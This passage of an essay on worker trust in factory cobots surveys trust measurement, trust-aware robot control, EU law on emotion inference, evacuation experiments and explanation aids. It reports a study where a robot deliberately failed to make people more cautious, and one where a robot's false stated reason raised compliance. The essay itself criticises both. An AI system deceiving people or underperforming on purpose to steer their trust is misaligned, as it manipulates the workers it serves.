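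*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) criticises how researchers build trust scales. Malle and Ullman's scale, for example, is based largely on how people react to written descriptions, and may not work reliably in real encounters. The paper proposes that the people affected help design the measure. In a factory, workers would probably add a question about who sets the pace of work.

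Charalambous and colleagues include a guide for employers, whose instructions assure workers that "it is the effectiveness of the collaboration being assessed and not you" and that their answers will be anonymous. But the paper also recommends using the scale to find individual operators who need more training, for instance because they gave the gripper low marks, and an employer cannot do that with anonymous answers. A worker who suspects her answers will be used this way may rate the gripper higher than she actually trusts it, to avoid being sent on a course.

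### Estimating trust from movement

A questionnaire filled in at the end of a shift also comes too late to make a robot arm slow down when it frightens someone, and asking workers every few minutes would interrupt their work. Researchers have therefore looked for physical signs of trust. *Modelling and Measuring Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* describes an experiment that recorded the brain activity, skin conductance, breathing and eye behaviour of 50 people during a game, using more equipment than most factories would ask people to wear all day.

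Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, measured trust through movement instead. In their experiment, a person held a beaker while a robot arm brought a second beaker and poured its contents into the first. The researchers told participants that the beakers contained hazardous chemicals, but they actually contained coarse salt. The 14 participants were students and research staff with an average age of 29.

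Each person did the task 16 times. The robot's motion varied in duration (5 to 10 seconds), distance from the person's body (52 to 65 centimetres) and maximum height (26 to 40 centimetres). After the second cycle, the participant chose which of the two motions better promoted trust. After each later cycle, they compared the new motion with their favourite so far, and an algorithm used the answer to choose the next motion. This gave 15 comparisons per person, or 210 in total.

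A motion-tracking suit recorded the person's head and body, and the researchers estimated gaze from head direction. For each comparison, they calculated how much each signal changed between the two motions. They dropped a measure of attention to the gripper because it overlapped with attention to the task. They then trained several standard models to predict the person's choice from the remaining signals.

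| Signal | Pattern in the best model |
|---|---|
| Delay between the robot's start and the person's | Large changes in either direction went with rejecting the new motion |
| Attention to the task | A large drop went with choosing the new motion |
| Match between the speeds of hand and robot | A closer match went with choosing it |
| Movement of the head from its starting point | More movement went with choosing it, freezing with rejecting it |
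| Smoothness and curvature of the robot's path | Large increases did not consistently help |

The best model combined the predictions of three others and was right in 84.07% of cases, compared with 80% or 81% for each of the three alone. Guessing would have been right about half the time. If the model's accuracy held up in a factory, it would be impressive for a system that uses only movement.

Campagna and colleagues used nested five-fold cross-validation: they repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, tuning the settings within the training part. This guards against some kinds of overfitting. But they did not divide the data by person, so a model could train on some of a participant's choices and be tested on others. Predicting the choices of a new worker would be harder.

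They had also added 630 artificial comparisons to the 210 real ones, and gave each artificial one the majority label of its five nearest real neighbours. They describe doing this before evaluating the models, so the test data probably included artificial cases. A model can score well on those just by learning the labelling rule, and one of the three models they combined classifies cases by their nearest neighbours. Testing only on real choices by people left out of the training would give a fairer estimate.

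The most influential signal was each person's delay divided by the duration of the robot's motion, which the researchers also varied. A one-second delay therefore counts as 0.2 in a five-second motion and 0.1 in a ten-second one, even though the person behaved the same way. So some of what the model learned about people may reflect the robot's speed.

Even a perfect prediction would identify only which motion a participant preferred, not whether they trusted it. A participant who chose the slower of two motions might trust both or neither, and one who chose the faster might have wanted to finish. Campagna and colleagues acknowledge that the choices do not measure absolute trust, but they plan to combine the signals into a continuous trust score, weighted for each individual, that the robot could use as it works.

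The individual weights are necessary because people differ. Greater trust went with less attention to the task for participant 14, but with more attention for participant 6. With the wrong profile loaded, a cobot could record a worker's growing unease as growing confidence. Fatigue could also be mistaken for distrust, since a worker in her seventh hour may start late, move less and fall out of step with the arm.

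### Robots that act on the estimate

In trust-aware control, the robot's program estimates how much the person trusts it, predicts how each available action would change that trust and what the person would then do, and picks the action with the best expected result. The robot might slow down, leave a task to the person or display an explanation.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) gives a well-developed version. A robot clears a table of objects that include water bottles and a wine glass, and the person can let it proceed or intervene. The program cannot observe trust directly, so it treats trust as a hidden quantity θ and updates its estimate after each event e, such as the robot succeeding with a bottle or the person stepping in to save the glass:

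θ_(t+1) ~ N(α_e·θ_t + β_e, σ_e²)

The new level of trust is the old one multiplied by α, plus a constant β, with some random variation set by σ. The researchers estimated these three values for each type of event from people's behaviour and ratings. Suppose, for illustration, that trust runs from 1 to 7, that success gives α = 0.9 and β = 0.7, and that failure gives α = 0.8 and β = 0.4. Someone who starts at 4 would on average reach 4.81 after three successes. One failure would then lower their trust to 4.25, undoing most of the gain.

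The researchers tested the method on 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot. As they had expected, estimated trust rose gradually with successes and dropped with failures. The robot learned to move low-risk objects first, so that people would trust it by the time it reached for the glass. It also sometimes failed on purpose. In the model, a person who trusts the robot too much may let it move a glass it is likely to break, and a small failure first makes them more careful. The researchers concluded that maximising trust does not always produce the best performance.

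That result is valuable but uncomfortable. A cobot that deliberately fumbled a housing to make a worker more cautious would be deceiving her, even if this protected her hand. Telling her how often it drops things would be more honest.

Many designs aim only to raise trust. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), a survey, describes most performance-based models as feedback loops that adjust the robot to the person's expectations "to convince a human to act trusting toward robot". *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) adds that a robot should form its own trust in its human partner. This has a practical use, because a cobot that can predict a partner's slip can prepare for it. But storing an estimate of how far a machine can rely on each worker amounts to reviewing that worker's performance.

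Most of this research concerns one robot and one person, and a holonic factory would have more uses for a trust estimate. If the cobot's holon shared the estimate, order holons could send rushed jobs to whoever shows least discomfort, a misuse also possible with fatigue estimates. The cobot's holon might also attribute a worker's unease to the wrong cause, because it has data about its own movements but none about, for example, an argument with her supervisor.

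### Should a machine be measuring this at all?

The best argument for letting machines measure trust is that it could help workers who do not speak up. A temporary worker on her second day may be afraid of the cobot's arm and more afraid of complaining. If the cobot detected that she had frozen and backed off a little, she would benefit without having to ask. *A Digital Twin Driven Human Centric Ecosystem for Industry 5.0* extends this idea to the whole plant, where every machine would respond to the operator's needs and condition through a digital twin of that person. Continuous measurement could also reveal overtrust, for instance if someone stopped watching a robot that still made mistakes.

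A button marked "slower" would do some of this without sensors or ambiguity, but other people can see who presses it. Sensors therefore help most with workers who are afraid to press it, though those workers also have the most to fear from a record of their unease.

A system that uses a trust score to guide its behaviour can make workers' trust less well calibrated. In Campagna and colleagues' experiment, people tended to prefer robot motions during which they paid less attention to the task. A robot that adjusted itself to raise a score based on those preferences could favour movements that encourage people to look away while it pours chemicals. A trust score can also miss a fault. In the steel housing case, the arm moved as it always had until the accident, so the worker had no reason for unease. A trust score would have been high even though the stopping time was wrong, so a company that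 can afford only one new measurement should measure the brakes' performance.

Factories could also use the data for other purposes, so Cardin and Trentesaux's warning in *Design and Use of Human Operator Digital Twins in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* applies here too. Suppose a factory builds a twin of each worker so that benches adjust to their height and cobots to their pace, and the workers welcome it. A year later the manager has to cut two jobs and uses the same software to sort the twins by average reaction time.

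*Human Digital Twins*, a literature review, distinguishes digital models, shadows and twins of people by how closely data connect the person and the copy. Broadly, someone updates a model by hand, a shadow receives data from the person automatically, and a full twin also sends something back, such as a slower supply of parts. A shadow that only reports to a manager collects as much data about the worker as a twin does, but gives her less in return. The review names security, privacy and consent as central problems. Workers may be no freer to refuse a twin than to refuse a fast pace of work.

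Protecting workers can require tracking them. A limit of 30 heavy lifts an hour works only if a program counts each worker's lifts, and a robot arm cannot keep its distance from a person it does not detect. But some measurements need far less data than others. A safety scanner needs a body's position for a fraction of a second and no name. A lift limit needs an hour of timestamps, and a fatigue estimate needs hours of movement data. A personal trust score needs detailed motion capture of an identified individual over many sessions, because the same signal can mean opposite things in different people. It is also the least proven of the four.

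For now, occasional anonymous questionnaires are probably the better way to measure workers' trust in the robot arm, with separate questions about the schedule and the employer. If a factory wants a cobot that reacts to unease, its engineers could keep the cobot's estimate of a worker's unease inside that cobot, use it only to make the cobot slow down or move away, and delete it at the end of the shift. Order holons would never receive the estimate, nor would a manager deciding whose jobs to cut.

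### What European law allows

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission explains how it interprets the ban in *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

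A cobot that estimates trust from movement clearly meets two conditions for the ban. It is used in a workplace, since the Commission explicitly counts factories as workplaces. The ban also covers only inferences from biometric data, and the Commission counts body posture, movement and eye tracking as sources of such data. The remaining question is whether trust is an emotion.

The Act's examples of emotions include happiness, anger, shame and satisfaction, but not trust. Its preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Under the Commission's reading, a cobot's inferences about a worker would probably fall out as follows:

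| What the system infers | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| She is 1.09 metres away | No |
| She is frowning | No, unless the system uses the frown to infer an emotion |
| She is tired | No, fatigue is a physical state |
| She is anxious about the arm | Yes, unless the safety exception applies |
| She has been stressed all week | Yes, the exception does not cover general monitoring of stress |
| She would choose the slower of two motions | Probably not |
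| Her trust in the robot has fallen to 0.4 | Unclear, but quite possibly |

A company that sold a live trust score for factories today would be taking a considerable legal risk. The Commission wants a broad reading of "emotions" and warns companies not to evade the ban by talking about "attitudes" instead. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and engineers often promote these systems as a way to detect discomfort. The Commission also considers it prohibited for a school to use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention, and a trust score uses the direction of a worker's head in a similar way. A manufacturer could still argue that trust is a belief about a machine rather than a feeling, and that its model only predicts which motion someone will prefer. The Commission's warning does not settle the matter, because its example is an angry attitude, which is plainly an emotion.

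According to *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the safety exception covers only the protection of life and health where there is an explicit need, and the data may not serve any other purpose. A cobot that stopped because a worker appeared to be panicking might qualify, but one that smoothed its movements to raise output would not.

The same analysis identifies two points where the ban's scope is unclear. Fatigue and pain can produce expressions that look like emotions, so one camera may support both a lawful inference and a forbidden one. The ban also mentions only emotions, but the Commission reads it as covering intentions too. That could matter for cobots, because many try to predict where a person is about to reach. The safety exception should cover predictions that prevent a collision, but it is less certain to cover those that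 only save half a second per housing.

The ban may stop the cobot from inferring that the tired worker resents its pace, but not from inferring that she is too tired to keep up, even though the second inference could do her more harm.

Her fatigue data falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which requires an employer to have a lawful basis for collecting personal data and limits its use for new purposes. The manager who sorted the twins by reaction time would probably break that limit, but the workers could challenge this only if they found out. Regulators enforce the GDPR against this kind of monitoring. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the law by using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of employees and customers, and told the bank to stop. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority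 treated the recordings as ordinary personal data. The GDPR reserves the term "biometric data" for data that can identify someone uniquely, so a worker's movements may not receive the law's strictest protection.

Legal protections have other gaps. According to Global Compliance News, the GDPR's general ban on automated decisions applies only to fully automated ones, so it may not cover a manager who makes the final choice from a ranked list. A newer directive gives stronger safeguards only to people who work through online platforms, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. Aloisi and De Stefano add that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets.

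The European Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management. At the end of November 2026, Aloisi and De Stefano reported that one of the Commission's vice-presidents hoped for adoption in early December. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to ban intrusive surveillance and keep employers responsible for software they buy. Some members of the European Parliament would go further. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* reports that all the political groups on the employment committee supported a ban on emotional surveillance and on real-time monitoring. Banning emotional surveillance would remove much of the doubt about trust scores. Lawmakers would have to word the ban on real-time monitoring carefully, because the scanner that stops a robot arm before it reaches a worker also monitors her in real time.

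## What brings workers' trust into line with an agent's reliability

How much a worker should rely on a machine depends on how often it is right and on how the harm from a mistake compares with the effort of guarding against one.

### How much reliance is right

Suppose a cobot presses a seal into each housing before handing it over. The worker can check the seal, which takes 20 seconds, or skip the check. If a bad seal gets past her, someone spends 600 seconds taking the finished unit apart. When the cobot fits a share r of the seals correctly, skipping the check costs 600 × (1 − r) seconds a part on average, so it pays only if

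r > 1 − 20/600 ≈ 96.7%

| Cobot's reliability | Average cost of skipping every check | Cost of checking every part |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 s | 20 s |
| 95% | 30 s | 20 s |
| 96.7% | 20 s | 20 s |
| 99% | 6 s | 20 s |

A worker's wrong belief about the cobot's reliability does damage only when her estimate and the true figure fall on opposite sides of the threshold for checking. If the cobot is right 95% of the time and she believes 99%, she will skip the checks and lose 10 seconds a part compared with checking. Undertrust can waste more time. If the cobot is right 99% of the time and she believes 90%, she checks everything and wastes 14 seconds a part. But if she believes 80% when the truth is 95%, she loses nothing, because she would be right to check anyway.

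The calculation assumes that a check catches every fault, fixing a fault takes no extra time, only time matters, and every part is equally likely to be bad. The last assumption matters a good deal. Suppose one housing in five is steel and all the bad seals are in those. The cobot's overall reliability is still 95%, but a quarter of the steel parts are faulty, and a worker who checks only the steel parts spends an average of 4 seconds a part instead of 20. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is only complying, even if she gets good results.

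In an emergency the costs are lives. In Trentesaux and Karnouskos's simulated plant fire, the best advice saved 32 of the 37 workers, the worst saved 12, and a plain alarm with no advice saved 28. If a system gives the best advice with probability p and the worst otherwise, following it pays on average only if

32p + 12(1 − p) > 28, or p > 80%

The numbers come from a rough model in which everybody obeys, and the threshold depends on those numbers. For example, if the bad advice sent people to the north exit, where 21 were saved, the threshold would be about 64%.

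When people can get hurt, the average outcome is not enough to decide whether to follow an agent's advice. At 85% reliability, following the advice saves 29 people on average, one more than the alarm, but in about one fire in seven, 16 people die whom the alarm would have saved. No factory has enough fires for these gains and losses to average out. They may also fall on different people. If a worker skips a safety check, her employer saves time while she risks injury. One rescue worker interviewed for *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* said that even a 1% failure rate was unacceptable. That standard may be reasonable underground, though it would be far too strict for seals.

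### The evacuation experiment

The best-known evidence of overtrust in robots comes from a staged fire. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues asked volunteers, mostly students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that the robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, first led some of them into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

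All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it perform badly. In smaller follow-up tests, which brought the total to 42 volunteers, some people followed it even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. Participants began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and some still followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

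This striking result comes from a small experiment and has other possible explanations. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers suggested that the volunteers may have felt in no real danger, been polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, defines overtrust as underestimating the harm that could come from following a robot, the chance that it is wrong, or both. The staged fire showed what people did but not how they judged these risks. Also, a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room might still have the right exit stored.

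Later experiments by some of the same researchers gave different results. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2020) had a robot guide each of 480 online participants to a meeting room in a simulated office, either directly or in a pointless figure of eight. Then an emergency began. In some versions, one robot led the way out. In others, a robot pointed to a second robot further along, which pointed to a third. Half the participants also saw a crowd running the other way.

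| Share who followed the robots | Robot had made no mistake | Robot had made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One robot leads, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| One robot leads, crowd goes the other way | 45% | 12% |
| Robots pass people on, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Robots pass people on, crowd goes the other way | 2% | 3% |

These participants did hold mistakes against the robot, and most of them preferred to follow other people. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) also reports that most people in simulation follow the crowd. The volunteers in the smoke had no crowd to follow. Perhaps people rely on a robot of doubtful reliability when they have no better guide, which would fit both results. In a factory fire, a worker would usually have colleagues to follow.

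Evacuating on a screen is also very different from standing in real smoke. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) proposes virtual reality as a compromise and lists questions that the original experiment left open, such as whether people's earlier attitudes and the robot's human-like looks matter. But *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) found that people beside a real robot based their trust on its presence and on watching it, while people in the virtual version judged it by its results. Findings about trust from virtual reality may therefore not apply on a shop floor.

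Outside emergencies the evidence is just as mixed, so a designer cannot assume that workers will always err in one direction. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot contradicted what people remembered, and many were likely to follow its recommendation even when they suspected a malfunction or interference. By contrast, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams with AI helpers and found more undertrust than overtrust. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer.

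### Showing what the robot will do next

Making the robot's next movement obvious can help. *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2026) reports two laboratory studies, the second a full replication of the first, in which people predicted where an industrial cobot's arm would go. The cobot displayed an arrow, a pair of eyes that looked at the target, or nothing. The eyes drew people's attention to the target sooner, and people predicted the movement faster as long as the display was reliable. When the cobot moved somewhere other than indicated, people with either kind of cue became slower for a while.

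That temporary slowdown is roughly what we would expect from good calibration, since people relied on the cue less after it had misled them. However, they were predicting a movement and had nothing to lose if they were wrong.

A display can also reassure people without helping them judge a robot's reliability. *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange* tested visual displays of a robot's status and intentions on 24 users, whose trust was closely tied to how well they could understand the robot. Between 16 and 18 of them said that the two richer displays helped them understand the situation, and some said they felt safer. To find out whether they were actually safer, researchers would have to give the same display to a robot that sometimes failed.

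Engineers can also build the signal into the movement. Suppose an arm could be reaching for either of two trays 10 centimetres apart. If it moves in a straight line, the two possible paths are only about 3 centimetres apart when it has covered a third of the distance, so a worker can hardly tell which tray it is heading for. A legible movement swings towards the correct side early, which makes the path slightly longer. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) created this kind of ambiguity with a real arm and two closely spaced objects. Its 15 participants rated how intuitive the robot was and how well they had worked with it. The study did not stop the arm halfway to ask where they thought it was going, because that would have disrupted the work and raised safety concerns. The ratings are therefore only indirect evidence of whether people recognised the arm's goal sooner. The arm also moved at no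 more than 5 centimetres a second, a twentieth of the speed of the cobot that broke the worker's wrist.

Factories are also cluttered, and a stack of boxes may block a path that swings wide to make a robot's goal clear. *Through the Clutter* (2024) notes that earlier tests of such legible motion used simple, uncluttered scenes, and it compares two ways of planning the motion in cluttered and uncluttered workspaces.

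A more direct way to prevent overtrust is to show people what the robot cannot do, so that they know where not to rely on it. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) studied 41 people working on an assembly task with a robot whose field of view was narrower than they might assume. Augmented reality markers showed the limits of its view, either around the robot's eyes and head or out in the workspace. People judged what the robot could see most accurately when the markers were placed directly in the workspace, although they took longer to interpret them.

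None of these aids would have prevented the accident with the steel housing. Even if the arm's eyes had looked at the right spot and its path had been perfectly legible, the arm would still have taken too long to stop.

### Confidence and explanations

A confidence display shows how sure the agent is about each job. If the figures are accurate, so that jobs marked 95% turn out right 95% of the time, a worker can check the seals marked below 96.7% and pass the rest. She would get the benefit of checking only the steel parts without discovering the pattern herself. But the figure reflects only what the agent's model includes. The cobot's holon could have displayed complete confidence in the steel job, because the housing weighed less than the cobot's maximum load.

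The best factory evidence on such aids comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Workers from one shift at a Siemens factory each inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for missing, wrong or faulty components, for a total of 9,600 inspections. Every worker had a picture of a faultless product for comparison and an AI score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). Some workers, chosen at random, also had a heatmap showing where the AI suspected a defect.

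Workers with the heatmap averaged 96.3% on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to good and defective products. Workers with only the score averaged 88.6%. The AI on its own reached 95.6%, so people who saw only its score did worse than the AI would have done without them, often because they overruled it when it was right. The heatmap did not slow anyone down. (Since everybody saw the score, the experiment cannot show how much a confidence display is worth on its own.)

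Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on 240 online participants who judged used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. The table shows how behaviour changed when people got an explanation.

| Participants | Followed correct advice | Overruled wrong advice |
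|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Radiologists | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| Online participants | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |

Explanations made all three groups follow correct advice more often, but only the factory workers became better at catching mistakes. The online participants' overall accuracy rose by about three points, mainly because agreeing more often with an adviser that is usually right produces more right answers. Their trust rose and their judgement did not improve. (The small fall in how often they overruled wrong advice could easily be chance.)

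The most likely reason for the difference is that the factory workers could check the explanation. A heatmap marks one spot on a circuit board, and the reference picture shows what should be there, whereas a highlighted shadow on an X-ray still needs interpreting. A written reason for a car's price describes the AI's reasoning but adds no evidence about the car. This is also how Mishra and colleagues explain their result.

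On average, explanations improve performance very little. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments with 7,706 participants and found that adding an explanation to an AI's advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. The gain was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which was not statistically significant, and 0.28 in those with the highest. Compared with no help, AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice. Even in visual inspection, where explanations are most likely to help, *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) found that highlights in a simulated chocolate factory helped when the AI was right but did harm or had no effect when it was wrong. It found little sign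 of overreliance, though.

An explanation can also lead people to trust a machine more than its reliability warrants. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used the online emergency with the crowd and the robot that had already gone in circles. When the robot gave no message, 12% of people followed it. When it asked them to follow "because I know the closest exit", 44% did, although the reason was false because both exits were equally far away. With the empty reason "because I am a robot", 25% followed, but the increase over 12% was not statistically significant. A much longer explanation persuaded no more people than the short one and delayed them by about seven seconds.

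### Practising with mistakes

Workers can also learn how reliable a machine is by seeing it fail. Merchán-Cruz and colleagues propose "failure-mode drills", in which people deliberately face an AI's errors so that they learn to detect and correct them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests that an organisation secretly plant mistakes in an AI's output, much like sending staff a fake phishing email, then see who catches them and decide whether people need training. Neither publication tests its drill on workers.

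The best evidence on what such training needs comes from an online task. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer hard questions about physics, probability and logic, then discuss five of them with an AI adviser. For the first four conversations, some advisers always argued for the right answer and others for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to accept advice from the helpful adviser 67% of the time and from the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%.

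Participants' reliance on the advice also started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes, so they were mostly learning when to stop trusting it. Most had no independent way to judge the advice. In an earlier test, a similar group working alone got only 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing between two answers.

Once the worker stops checking the seals, she also stops finding out whether the cobot was right. Someone at the end of the line discovers the bad seals hours later. If the factory told her about each one, she would quickly learn how reliable the cobot is. In an hour of 180 housings, she would expect nine bad seals at 95% reliability and about two at 99%. Reporting faults to the bench where they arose is cheap and probably does more to calibrate trust than giving the cobot a pair of eyes.

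Drills could supplement these reports if the factory runs them carefully. Suppose the cobot fits 99% of seals correctly and the factory plants another five bad ones in every hundred. A worker who finds them all will put the cobot's reliability at about 94% and start checking everything, which wastes 14 seconds a part. The factory therefore has to tell her afterwards which faults it planted. It should also agree the drills with the crew beforehand, keep individual results from whoever decides on contracts, and never plant a fault in anything that protects people, such as the brakes.

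### Apologies and repairs

Engineers have also tried to restore trust after a robot fails. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory study in which 30 students did construction-style tasks with a four-legged robot. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall and reported how many were left in the store. It showed a happy face after a success, and after a failure it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

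In the delivery task, average trust on a 100-point scale rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the success, fell to 57.0 after the failure and recovered to 65.6 after the apology, regaining 44% of what it had lost. In the counting task, it regained 38%. Everyone received the apology, so the experiment cannot show how much trust would have recovered without one.

It isn't clear that a factory should want this effect, because any trust the apology restored did not reflect an improvement in the robot's reliability. The students seem to have partly noticed this, since in the delivery task their ratings of the robot's warmth recovered fully but their ratings of its competence recovered only in part. Among the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots, the apology in that task lowered trust further.

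A better way to repair trust is to give the worker new evidence, as the test with the dummy did after the accident with the steel housing. If she then trusts the arm more, she has good reason to. To restore her trust in her managers, the factory would also have to change how it approves new parts.

### Reasons, certificates or experience?

An agent whose ethical behaviour comes from its own reasoning may be able to give workers its reasons, but the evidence suggests that these help bring trust into line with reliability only if workers can check them. If the agent says, "I have slowed down because your grip slipped twice," the worker can compare this with what she felt in her hand. She cannot see the calculation behind "I have slowed down because the strain on you outweighs the delay," and people may well accept such an explanation simply because it sounds like a reason.

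People who favour proven limits would base trust on testing and certification. They are right about rare dangers, because nobody can learn about these from experience. After a year at the bench without an accident, perhaps 1,500 hours, a worker can conclude only that dangerous failures probably occur less than once in 500 hours. One every 500 hours would be an appalling record for a safety system, yet a year without an accident can easily make a worker overconfident.

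None of these experiments tested whether a certificate changes how much workers trust a machine. The mine rescue workers in *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* relied on what they had seen in the field, and one wanted to see the trials firsthand before believing a system was accurate. A factory could apply this by running the stopping test in front of the crew whenever a heavier part arrives.

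Experience corrects trust much better when errors are frequent, visible and harmless, such as bad seals, provided that people hear about them. But people can work beside a cobot without understanding it clearly. *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* studied operators at real cobot workstations and found that a third had trouble perceiving key elements of the situation. Nine of them filled in questionnaires about both manual and collaborative work, and reported far less autonomy with the cobot. One said that operators adapt to the system instead of the other way round.

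The study did not test whether having more say would have improved their calibration, but it does point to a problem that no display can solve. If the cobot supplies a housing every 20 seconds, the worker has no time for a 20-second check, even if she doubts the seals. She may know that the cobot is only 95% reliable and still have to pass every part. To act on well-calibrated trust, she needs a manager to give her the authority to slow the supply.

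### When many holons decide

The worker has so far had one cobot to judge, but in a holonic factory her job may depend on a product holon, an order holon, a scheduler and several machines. Suppose five holons contribute to each housing, each is right 99% of the time, their errors are independent and any one error spoils the part. Each holon is above the 96.7% threshold, but all five are right only 0.99⁵ ≈ 95.1% of the time, so she should check. Even if she judged each holon's reliability perfectly, she would overtrust the system if she trusted the finished housing as much as she trusted each holon.

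Agreement between holons helps a worker judge the outcome only if the holons have separate evidence. If two holons each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and err independently, they are right about 98.8% of the time when they agree, and she can skip the check. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, their agreement adds nothing, so the figure stays at 90% and she should check. The screen would not show her which case applies.

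People seem to treat any agreement as confirmation. Some of Mishra and colleagues' participants saw two assessments of each car, one from photographs and one from technical specifications, along with the overall advice. Both assessments came from the same AI model, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed. When participants saw the assessments agree, they caught 25% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when the assessments were hidden. Seeing them disagree made no difference to what participants did. Similarly, in *AI, Take the Wheel*, two AIs that agreed on a wrong answer persuaded quiz teams to give up a correct one more than 10% of the time, against 1.7% overall.

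These were online and quiz tasks, but the accident with the steel housing has the same structure. Green ticks from all three holons on a screen would have looked reassuring, although none of the holons had checked the braking time.

Explanations are also harder to give. Each holon can explain its own step (the scheduler chose the earliest finish, for example), but none stores the reason heavy jobs keep arriving at one bench, because that pattern results from all their choices together. A language model could write a fluent summary of the messages between holons, but people readily accept reasons that sound informative, so the summary might do more harm than good unless the worker could check it against the record.

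A more modest display would probably serve her better. It could list which facts somebody has verified for this job and which nobody has, so that "braking time for this part: not measured" would appear beside the three ticks. It could show how often jobs at her bench went as planned over the past month, which measures the whole chain. It could also state limits that hold whatever the holons negotiate, such as the maximum of 30 heavy lifts an hour that her own holon enforces. She can count lifts herself, so she could trust that limit without understanding how the holons bargain.

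A worker needs to update her trust when the holons change. A month of good results is weak evidence that a scheduler added this morning is reliable, so the display should mark which results predate it.

### A study that could settle the matter

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two. People may ignore a display after a month, and trust restored by an apology may not last until the next shift. Researchers need a trial of at least a year in working factories, with real changes in parts, machines and staff.

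The trial should randomly assign whole crews to different arrangements, because colleagues talk to one another. One group would get explanations from the agents. Another would get test results and a demonstration whenever something changed. A third would get reports of every fault that passed their bench. A fourth would get the same reports and could also slow the supply and check more. A comparison group would continue as before.

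The researchers would record how reliable each function was and ask workers to estimate it, for example by guessing how many of the next hundred seals would be good. Most importantly, they would record what workers did. Using the times from the seal example, they could calculate how many seconds each crew lost compared with the best pattern of checking, which would measure overtrust and undertrust in the same unit. They would use anonymous questionnaires to ask about the cobot, the schedule and the employer separately.

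Reliability would also have to change during the trial. A new type of housing might lower the cobot's success with seals from 99% to 95%, and a later correction might raise it again. A well-calibrated crew would check more after the drop and less after the correction. In some periods, several holons should approve a job based on the same incomplete data, to test whether the crews notice. All these faults would have to be harmless. For the brakes, the researchers could use a dummy and ask the crew beforehand where they expect the arm to stop.

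If crews given explanations tracked changes in an agent's reliability as accurately as crews given fault reports, the case for agents that give reasons would be much stronger. If only the crews with control over the pace adjusted their checking, factories would have to change the work before buying better displays.
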